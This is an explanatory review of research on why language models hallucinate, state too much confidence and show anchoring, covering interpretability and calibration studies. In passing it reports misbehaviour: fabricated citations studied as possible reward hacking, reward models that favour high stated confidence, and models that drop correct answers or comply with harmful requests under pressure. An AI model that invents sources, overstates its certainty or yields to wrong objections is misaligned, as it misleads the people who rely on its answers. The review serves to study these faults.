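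With sparse autoencoders, they looked for features that were active on known names and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features worked across all four subjects. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from an invented "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name features were also active more often on the titles of songs released after the models' training.

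Ferrando and colleagues then steered Google's chat-tuned version of the smaller model and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to that feature, it declined much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could still make the model invent an answer. When asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, the unaltered model declined to answer, while the steered one made up an answer.

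Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism with activation patching. Early parts of the model combine a name's tokens into one representation, and later parts retrieve facts from it. The unknown-name feature weakens this retrieval by reducing the later parts' attention to the name. They had found the features in the base model, so post-training seems to have attached the assistant's refusals to a signal that already existed.

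Anthropic's researchers reported a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When that model plays the assistant, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* calls this a "default refusal" circuit and explains that it can fail when a name, such as Andrej Karpathy's, is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model lacks the fact the user wants.

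This would also be a natural explanation of the birthday example. Kalai has published many papers, so DeepSeek-V3 may have recognised his name without having his birthday. Nobody has traced that error, however, and the evidence from Gemma is stronger for one half of the mechanism than for the other. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reliably caused refusals, while strengthening the known-name feature did little to remove them. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers used a heavy push, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point. (Pushing equally hard on random features served as a control.)

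"Hallucination" describes this mechanism poorly, because the model has recognised the name correctly. "Bullshit" doesn't fit well either, because a model with a signal for whether it can recall facts about someone isn't simply indifferent to whether it has an answer. The closest human experience is probably recognising a face and wrongly expecting the name to follow. That comparison at least identifies the step that needs repair, from recognising a name to attempting an answer. But Ferrando and colleagues warn that this "knowledge awareness" may be specific to recalling facts, so it isn't evidence that the model can detect its own limits in general.

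### Are there hallucination neurons?

If a few parts of a model caused its false statements, the obvious repair would be to switch them off. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for such parts among a model's neurons, the simple units that make up its layers. They put trivia questions to six models ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. For each neuron they measured its share of the layer's output while the model was producing the answer itself:

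share = ‖the neuron's own output‖ / ‖the layer's total output‖

They then fitted a statistical model that predicts false answers from these shares and gives most neurons a weight of zero. The "H-Neurons" are the neurons with a positive weight, usually fewer than one in a thousand.

These neurons detect false answers better than randomly chosen neurons. In Gemma 3 27B they classified 83.6% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 65.2% for the same number of random neurons. Detection also worked on most models when the questions were about invented things, such as the maker of a medicine that doesn't exist. In Llama 3.1 8B it failed on these questions, with 43.1% correct compared with 50.6% for random neurons. That result is hard to reconcile with the "remarkable robustness" that Gao and colleagues claim.

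They next multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more willing to accept false premises (such as a question about cats' feathers), follow misleading passages, drop correct answers when a user objected, and help with harmful requests. These increases weren't always steady. Neurons that only stored false facts shouldn't affect how models respond to harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", and compare a model that invents an answer to a person who lies to win social approval.

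Gao and colleagues' results on training fit that comparison poorly. The detectors also worked on the base models, and post-training had changed the H-Neurons less than most others, so these neurons existed before developers trained the model to please anyone. A base model may have learned compliance from the people in its training text, as the persona account would suggest. But Gao and colleagues also give a plainer explanation that requires no wish for approval, which is that next-token prediction rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true.

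In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues re-examined the claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using two related models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version. The detector could still pick out false answers. Given a random false answer and a random true one from Gemma, it would rate the false one as more likely to be false 50% of the time by guessing. It did so 81% of the time on trivia and 97% on biomedical questions, but only 63% on a set of ordinary web questions.

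The evidence that hallucination is located in these particular neurons is weaker. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had activity that correlated above 0.7 with that of neurons outside the selection. When several neurons carry similar signals, Gao and colleagues' statistical method tends to keep one more or less arbitrarily and discard the rest. A method that spreads the weight across similar neurons agreed with at most a quarter of the selections, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets. The neurons are better described as samples from a widespread pattern than as the place where hallucination happens.

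Switching off the H-Neurons didn't make the models more accurate. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the loss seems specific to the H-Neurons. The medical model lost 0.9 points on biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues didn't check whether the change also damaged the models' other abilities.

This test has a further problem, which Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring explains. The program that judged the answers counted every refusal as incorrect. If switching off the neurons made a model say "I don't know" instead of guessing, the user might be better off, but measured accuracy would fall because the model would lose its lucky guesses. The same rule may have put refusals among the "hallucinated" answers used to find the neurons, whereas Gao and colleagues had excluded refusals. The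 experiment therefore can't show whether suppression failed or partly worked.

Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing these neurons isn't an adequate repair, because a repair has to reduce false answers without making the model less useful. The neurons are more promising for detection. A system could use them to flag an answer for checking without anyone having to identify which of many similar neurons is responsible.

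### Citations on request

Studying fake references is another way to separate missing knowledge from the tendency to answer anyway. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asks whether models invent sources because training rewarded answers that look well supported. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi registered the predictions and methods before collecting any answers, which makes it harder to present an accidental finding as a predicted one.

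The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic science and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concerned well-known works, 100 concerned real but obscure ones, and 100 asked for works that don't exist. Naboulsi tested three open base models and three later post-training stages of each, for a total of twelve versions. Every version answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and one asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained any fake citation, and an answer without citations counted as honest.

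The clearest result compares the neutral prompt with the request for citations. The table shows the estimated share of answers with a fake citation.

| | Neutral prompt | Asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Length explains only part of this gap, because post-trained models fabricated 28.4 points more often when asked for citations than when asked for a longer answer.

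The base models seldom cited anything, so their low figures don't show that they were careful. Only 5% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained a citation, compared with 76% from its finished version. When Naboulsi added three more models, the difference fell to 41.5 points, though the increase in post-trained models hardly changed. One of the additions, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model, and its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when it was asked for sources.

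Fabrication also rose with post-training, from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage on questions about obscure works. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest on these questions, where a real source exists but the model probably hasn't memorised it and is most likely to invent one. But the rise was about as steep for well-known works, and slightly steeper for them in the fifteen-model analysis. The original design would have missed an effect of the expected size about a quarter of the time, so its null result was weak evidence against the prediction. The larger design had an 83% chance of finding such an effect, so its result is stronger evidence.

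Naboulsi's simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions. A model that follows a request for two citations but can't check whether they exist will produce fakes, even if no reward ever favoured fake citations. An answer with more citations is also more likely to count as fabricated, because one fake is enough. If each citation independently had a 40% chance of being fake, an answer with one would count as fabricated 40% of the time, and an answer with two 64% of the time. In the fifteen-model analysis, holding the number of citations constant shrank the effect considerably but didn't remove it.

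The timing of the rise favours the simpler explanation. Most of it came with supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate sample answers, before the stages that train it on preferences or rewards. Whoever wrote or chose the samples may have liked answers with sources, so incentives could still have contributed indirectly. Naboulsi found that a simple judge, trained only on surface features of citations, preferred the post-trained answers 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference almost disappeared (52%). A poorly designed reward would therefore favour more citations, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would favour citations for looking plausible.

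The exact rates are less reliable than the differences. An AI judge with web search classified most of the doubtful citations as real or fake. On a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, it found 78% of the fakes, and 78% of the citations it called fake were fake. No second person checked the hand labels.

### Matching repairs to causes

Each of these causes calls for a different repair, and the evidence for some of the repairs is thin.

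| Cause | Repair | Evidence for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The training text lacked the fact | Look the fact up | Search reduces errors but leaves many |
| Tests give no credit for "I don't know" | Print a penalty for errors in the question | It favours a method that cuts errors; its effect on training is unknown |
| A familiar name suppresses a refusal | Train the model to decline when it knows the name but not the fact | Steering can switch refusals on, but too broadly |
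| A user asks for sources that the model can't check | Check that each source exists, and don't reward their number | Checking works fairly well, but needs more than a database |
| Tokens hide a word's letters | Spell the word out first | DeepSeek-R1 counts correctly this way |

Letting a model look things up doesn't remove its tendency to guess, although "confabulation" suggests that repair. Naboulsi cites Magesh and colleagues, who found that commercial legal tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases even though they search a database before answering. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions have no answer to find. When a search fails, ordinary scoring still favours a guess. Further training to fill the gap also carries a risk. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on new facts first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

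Checking sources is also difficult. In a sample of 50 of Naboulsi's citations, lookups in scholarly and legal databases agreed with the human labels only 46% of the time, partly because a real work may be missing from the databases. Adding the AI judge raised agreement to 96%, but a judge that approved every citation would have scored 88%, because most of them were real. The refusal repair, by contrast, can make a model refuse too much. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player.

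So "hallucination" does cover several faults, at least in why the answer is missing. A birthday may be absent from the training text, a requested court case may never have existed, and the letters of DEEPSEEK are in the prompt but hidden by tokens. These errors might share a failure to hold an answer back. Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to give the birthday and the number of Ds only if it knew them, and it answered both times.

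The evidence for a shared internal cause is mixed. Gao and colleagues' detectors, trained on trivia, mostly carried over to invented medicines. But when Naboulsi trained a detector on true and false statements in one small model, it did no better than chance at spotting that model's fake citations, while a detector trained on citations did well. The two kinds of falsehood may still share a cause, because the first detector may have depended on the form of the statements. Even so, an engineer can't assume that a detector or repair for one kind of hallucination will work on another.

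## What causes overconfidence in models

Most people would call DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthday answers overconfident. In everyday use, the word suggests vanity or poor self-knowledge, but psychologists use it for at least three different things.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence, following a 2008 paper by Don Moore and Paul Healy. Overestimation is thinking you are better at something than you are. Overplacement is wrongly believing that you are better than other people. Overprecision is being too certain that you know the truth. One kind can occur without another. For example, a student who is convinced that she failed an exam she passed is overprecise but underestimates herself.

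Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes overestimation in a chatbot that was bad at the drawing game Pictionary and "didn't know that it was bad". In most studies of models, researchers instead ask how likely each answer is to be right. Michael and colleagues point out that this mixes overestimation with overprecision, because being too certain of an answer is the same as overestimating your chance of being right. To separate the two, a researcher could ask a model to estimate its total score on a test and then ask how sure it is of that estimate. None of the experiments below does this or measures overplacement.

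### Measuring the gap

A model is calibrated if, of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that are correct:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it states 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right. On the other 40 it states 50% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. Its average confidence is 74% and its accuracy is 69%. Its overall overconfidence is only 5 points because underconfidence on the second group partly offsets overconfidence on the first.

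If the model had stated 69% every time, its ECE would be zero, but users couldn't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure ranking, which is how often a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing). In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates scored 0.714 on ranking, so they were somewhat informative even about unsolved problems. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), depends on both calibration and ranking.

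Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. In one set, models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years of the actual age at death. The researchers calculated the true probabilities from US life tables. On average, the models gave a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within twenty years, when the true figure was 92.0%.

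People show this "hard-easy effect" too. The simplest explanation is that confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, so it would change less than accuracy does and be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even without any vanity. But in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues found that the confidence of three earlier models was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. It also shifted in stereotyped ways when they told the models to answer as an expert, a layman, or someone of a particular race, gender or age.

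Not all recent models are overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, but newer models weren't always better than older ones.

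### Probability, number and tone

A model's "confidence" can mean the probability it gives its answer, the number it states when asked how sure it is, or the tone of its prose. In the birthday example, nobody asked the model how sure it was. It sounded certain because it gave each date without hedging, but it gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that the probability of each was low.

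Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what a model's confidence rating represents. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to send it to a user or to reply "I don't know". If the rating were only an estimate of correctness, it should predict this choice no better than it predicts correctness. Across eight models, it predicted the choice considerably better, by an average of 0.16 on the ranking measure.

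A weak estimate of correctness could produce that gap if the model withheld every answer rated below some cutoff. To test this, Kumaran took four models that answer without written reasoning and removed the part of their ratings that answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the later choice (a median score of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). For these models, the rating seems to partly reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Answer probabilities predicted correctness better than the ratings did, though not consistently in models that reason first.

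*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. The model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, while detectors that read its internal activity scored 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions.

Researchers know least about tone, although it is the only sign of confidence users see unless they ask for a number. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, came closest to measuring it when they had models choose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". Michael and colleagues left out 54 responses that hedged with words such as "maybe" because they had no rule for scoring them.

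### What post-training does

OpenAI's GPT-4 report and other early studies found that base models' answer probabilities were well calibrated and that post-training worsened their calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues checked this on six newer open models, using multiple-choice exam questions. They compared the base versions with the post-trained versions, which they tested with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models without the template and 0.22 with it. Calibration worsened even though accuracy rose by about five points.

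However, well-calibrated answer probabilities don't guarantee well-calibrated stated confidence. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each possible answer, the six base models had expected calibration errors of 0.17 to 0.52. Post-training made all six worse, but it can't be the only cause because the base models already had these errors. The results don't rule out that models inherit overconfidence from human writing, a possibility that Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) examine.

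Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a more specific cause in one stage of post-training. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. After this stage, chatbots mostly gave confidence scores near the top of the scale, while earlier versions gave a wider range of scores.

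The researchers then gave reward models pairs of identical answers, one with a random confidence score of 7 to 10 attached and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the high score, even on bad answers. Training against such a reward model would teach a chatbot to state high confidence whatever its chance of being right. (Test scoring that rewards guessing is a separate pressure, since it affects whether a model answers at all.)

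If this explanation is correct, changing the reward should help. One of their repairs trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

r = q + 2 × (q − average q) × (s − 0.5)

Here q is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer one point above average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. For an answer one point below average, the gain and loss are swapped.

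Both repairs lowered ECE compared with ordinary training. The first lowered a Llama model's ECE on school maths problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73. Both repairs depend on how the reward model scores answers, so they would presumably work less well where it often scores wrong answers above right ones.

The 2026 results for GPT-5.6-sol and the Claude models suggest that a finished assistant need not be badly overconfident. They don't show which part of training made the difference, because they include no comparison of the models before and after post-training.

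### The parts that write a high number

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched two small post-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the components that produce high stated confidence. Each model answered three sets of factual questions, rating its confidence from 0 to 99 after each answer.

The researchers took questions that a model had got wrong and made a second version of each conversation, in which the correct answer replaced the model's own. They measured the model's leaning towards high numbers as

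L = average score for high numbers − average score for low numbers

where the scores are the raw values that the model converts into token probabilities. The high numbers ran from 70 to 99 and the low ones from 0 to 30. They kept the cases in which L fell sharply after the swap, meaning that the model had rated its own wrong answer far above the truth. Then they estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference, using a faster approximation of activation patching.

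The effect was concentrated in a small part of each network. The top 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of it, and cutting them removed 74% to 79% of the tendency towards high numbers. The most important components were in the middle and late layers, and about eight of the top ten were the same across question sets.

Zhao and colleagues next altered the top ten components while the model was rating its confidence. The gentler of their two methods subtracted part of the average difference in activity between the original and swapped conversations. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, the best settings cut ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. On multiple-choice exam questions, ECE fell less, from 0.28 to 0.19 in Qwen and from 0.17 to 0.07 in Llama.

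These figures overstate the benefit to a user. On PopQA, the setting that gave Llama its lowest ECE had a Brier score of 0.161, while a milder setting had a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The stronger change evidently brought average confidence closer to accuracy but lost some information about which answers were right. On the exam questions, Llama's best Brier score was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% confidence every time.

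To check whether the components respond to correctness, the researchers tried other replacements for Qwen's wrong answers. For example, when Qwen had wrongly called Henry Feilden an architect, they substituted "politician" (correct), "political leader" (correct), "priest" (wrong) or "board game" (absurd). On average, L fell by 8.5, 8.2, 7.7 and 8.7 respectively for these four kinds of replacement. Replacing the model's own answer therefore lowered confidence by about the same amount whether or not the replacement was correct.

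That is good evidence about these components, but it doesn't show that the models' confidence doesn't depend on correctness at all. Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which the truth lowered confidence. When they ran the same search on cases in which the truth raised it, they found different components, and none of the original top ten were in the new top ten.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. They found that the model forms its confidence while processing the answer, before anyone asks for a rating. It stores the result at the token just after the answer and retrieves it later. When they copied the activity at that token from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell. The stored activity accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence,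 compared with 10% for several measures of answer probability combined.

They interpret this as self-evaluation, similar to theories that people judge a decision using a separate process from the one that made it. Both results may be right, since a model can evaluate its answers and still have components that push the final number up. Kumaran's later work makes "evaluation" less clearly the right word, because in a newer Gemma model, activity at the same position predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (0.94 on the ranking measure) much better than whether the answer was right (0.66).

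### Changing its mind

Models can also abandon a correct answer as soon as someone disagrees, which does not look like overconfidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied both tendencies together in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. A model chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice from a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy. The researchers sometimes showed the model its first answer and sometimes replaced that answer with "xx". They measured confidence from the answer probabilities.

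Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, seeing it made no significant difference. People likewise tend to favour an option once they have chosen it.

The response to advice was less human. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to

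(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule required. Here, that would take it to about 37%, and it would switch. Agreement moved its confidence by roughly the right amount. People with confirmation bias do something close to the opposite, giving extra weight to information that supports their choice. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences makes models too deferential, but they didn't test this.

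Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related effect when they asked models how likely an answer was to be right. They put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how they asked. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 8 to 22 points. They propose moving the answer into the user's turn before asking for a rating, which improved calibration without retraining.

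They call the effect an "ownership bias", and here the human term suggests a useful repair. But telling someone to imagine that another person gave the answer asks them to change their attitude, whereas this repair changes the text the model receives. A general instruction to be humble might do harm if it made the model even quicker to give in to bad advice.

### Humility or arithmetic

In people, thinking about why they might be wrong reduces overconfidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that prompting models to do the same might help, but they didn't test this. Their indirect evidence is that reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.04 on the lifespan questions, compared with 0.15 for the other models. The models also differed in size and training, so reflection may not explain the difference. In Kraishan's comparison, longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce other biases, so it may not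 reliably reduce overconfidence either.

Recalibration doesn't require knowing why the model is overconfident. Platt scaling, for example, fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into the accuracy observed at that level. Zhao and colleagues fitted the curve on half of each question set and tested it on the other half. The table compares Platt scaling's ECE with the best result from their gentler change to the components.

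| Model and questions | No repair | Components changed | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, exam questions | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Llama, search questions | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Qwen, search questions | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

The curve did better every time, but it needs questions with known answers and may not work on new kinds of question. It also doesn't change how the model ranks answers by confidence, so it can't help a user whose model is equally confident in right and wrong answers. To tell those answers apart, developers need a better signal, perhaps from the model's internal activity, or a reward that depends on whether confidence matches quality.

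This gives some support to keeping the word "overconfidence". Michael and colleagues define it as average confidence minus accuracy, a formula borrowed from psychology that doesn't involve vanity or self-knowledge. Recalibration corrects exactly that gap. The definition is more precise than any in common use for "hallucination", and advice to make the model humbler comes from the everyday meaning of "overconfidence".

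The definition doesn't specify which kind of confidence to measure. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an expected calibration error of 0.06 when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used its answer probabilities, and 0.46 when they asked it to state its confidence as a percentage. Whether the model is badly calibrated therefore depends on which kind of confidence a researcher means.

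## Whether a bias shared with people has a shared cause

Researchers can measure anchoring, like overconfidence, with the same formula in people and in models. Similar scores don't show that both err for the same reason. Anchoring is a good case for testing whether the cause is shared, because researchers have searched inside models for its cause and tried several repairs. But psychologists disagree about what causes it even in people.

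### Two theories of anchoring in people

According to Tversky and Kahneman's theory of insufficient adjustment, people given the number 65 in the United Nations experiment start there, move down and stop too soon. In 1997 Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different theory, selective accessibility. In their theory, people first consider whether African countries' share could be about 65%, which brings to mind facts that fit a high figure, such as the size of Africa. Those facts are still fresh when people make their own estimate, and they push it up.

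The two theories suggest different remedies. If people stop adjusting too soon because they make too little effort, warnings or payment for accuracy should help. If, as selective accessibility holds, the anchor influences which facts come to mind, extra effort may only turn up more facts of the same kind, and thinking about evidence unconnected with the anchor would help more. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, cite findings that warnings and payment don't reliably reduce anchoring, which favours selective accessibility.

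However, one of the papers they cite, by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, supports adjustment when people supply the anchor themselves. For example, someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president may start from 1776 and adjust to a later year. In 1996, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that an unrelated number can also shift people's estimates, which neither theory easily explains. "Anchoring" may therefore cover several processes in people, and a model could share only one of them.

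### Similar answers, different causes

In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) uses the term "alignment as explanation fallacy" for inferring that people and models share a mechanism because they give similar answers. A digital clock and a mechanical clock show the same time by different means. Lin considers a close match between human and model answers necessary but not sufficient for equivalence.

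A little algebra shows how little the size of an anchoring effect reveals. Let g be the estimate someone would have given without the anchor a, and suppose that the final estimate is a mixture of the two:

estimate = w × a + (1 − w) × g

Insufficient adjustment produces this formula if a person starts at a and covers only a fraction 1 − w of the distance to g. Treating a as a hint can produce the same formula. Someone who knows nothing about fjords and is asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 of them might reasonably assume that the true figure is near 2,500, and average that with their own guess. So w can be the same whether a person has adjusted too little, which is an error, or has taken a hint, which may not be.

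Lin also argues that models and brains differ too much in structure and training to count as equivalent. This argument is weaker than the one about clocks and partly conflicts with it, because if different machinery can produce the same output, it might also carry out the same steps.

Better evidence would come from testing whether the same manipulations strengthen or weaken the effect in both models and people, as they should if the cause is shared. For example, Kin Fai Ellick Wong and Jessica Kwong reported in 2000 that 7,300 metres and 7.3 kilometres have different anchoring effects on people, although they are the same distance. Researchers could run that test on a model in an afternoon. The effect should also disappear for models in the conditions where it disappears for people.

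If the cause is shared, the model's internal steps should also match those proposed for people. A model computes its answer in successive stages called layers. If it adjusts from the anchor, its early layers should hold an estimate near the anchor, and later layers should move that estimate towards the final answer. Under selective accessibility, a high anchor should instead strengthen the model's internal activity for facts that fit a high answer, and suppressing that activity should remove the anchor's effect on the answer.

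### Measuring anchoring in models

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models on 100 questions, which DeepSeek-R1 drafted and people checked. Sixty used the two-step format of the United Nations experiment, first asking whether the answer was higher or lower than some number and then asking for an estimate. The other 40 began with a sentence containing an irrelevant number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight.

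For the two-step questions, the researchers used the Anchor Index, which Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995:

index = |median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

One question was how many billion cubic metres of water the world's avocado growers use each year, with anchors of 3.65 and 10.85. If a model's median estimates were 5.2 after the low anchor and 8.8 after the high one, its index would be 3.6 / 7.2 = 0.5, meaning the gap between its estimates was half the gap between the anchors. Under the mixture formula above, the index equals w.

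Huang and colleagues report that people usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. They counted a model as anchored on a question if its index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. (The medians in the United Nations experiment give an index of only 20/55, or 0.36. The most famous demonstration of anchoring in people would have missed this cutoff.)

By these measures, anchoring rates ranged from 22% of the questions for a large Qwen3 model that reasons before answering to 61% for a very small Qwen2.5 model. On the two-step questions, six of the 11 models had an average index within or above the human range. The five below it included GPT-4o and both reasoning models.

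Some of this anchoring may not be error. The anchors in the two-step questions lay between half and twice the true value, and the researchers chose questions that models were unlikely to know the answers to. A model that treated the anchor as a hint would often have improved its estimate. The stronger models were anchored much less often by irrelevant numbers, which offer no such help. The Qwen3 model was anchored on 33.3% of the two-step questions but only 5% of those with irrelevant numbers, and GPT-4o on 36.7% and 12.8%.

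The two formats had different scoring rules, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable. For irrelevant numbers, the researchers counted an average change of more than 20% from the original answer as significant, whether or not it was towards the anchor. If the slot machine's 114 lowered a model's estimate of a pelican's weight from 8 kilos to 6, that would count as anchoring. The Anchor Index has a similar flaw, because the researchers took its absolute value after finding that some models moved the opposite way on a few questions.

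### Looking for the anchor inside the model

To find where the anchor has its effect, Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They ran a question normally and recorded the model's internal activity. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of interest, including the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. Finally they repeated the noisy run while copying the original activity back in at one token and one layer. The measure of that spot's importance was

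recovery = D(normal, noisy) − D(normal, restored)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A large recovery means that restoring that spot brought the model's answer much closer to the original.

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and the model's own first answer, "higher" or "lower", hardly mattered. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and occurs mainly while the model combines tokens into meaningful units. They compare this to a simple form of selective accessibility.

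The evidence is too limited for that comparison. The researchers patched one fairly small model on only ten questions, all chosen because the model had shown anchoring on them. One would also expect roughly the same early effect from any informative word in a prompt. Later tokens take in information from earlier ones as the computation proceeds, and restoring the earlier token after that changes little. The experiment may have found when the anchor's information moved to later tokens, which isn't necessarily when it distorted the estimate.

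Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, isolated the anchor's influence more carefully. They gave four models 100 questions with nine possible answers each, after a sentence about a slot machine. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the slot machine's number. They measured

m = score of the correct answer − score of the answer equal to the anchor

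and estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the change in m when the number replaced the Xs.

The important connections were mostly in the early layers of the two Llama models, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in the middle and later layers of the two Qwen models. The two families might perform the same steps at different depths, or they might anchor in different ways. We don't yet know which, so anchoring may not have a single cause even among language models.

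Within a model, low and high anchors mostly acted through the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5% were the same for both, and connections identified with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. A repair for one direction might therefore work for both. But post-training changed which connections mattered most. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, Owusu and colleagues found that the top 5% of connections accounted for about 92% of the effect of low anchors, while the top 5% from the post-trained version accounted for 29%.

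The post-trained Qwen model's anchoring depended on the number of options, and it would be worth testing whether people's does too. The model moved towards both the low and the high anchor on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two options, where on average it moved away from the anchors.

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that models were less susceptible to anchors when they were more confident, whether or not they were right. People also rely on anchors less when they are more certain. But the hint explanation predicts the same pattern, since anyone who combines a hint with a guess should give the hint less weight when they are more confident in the guess.

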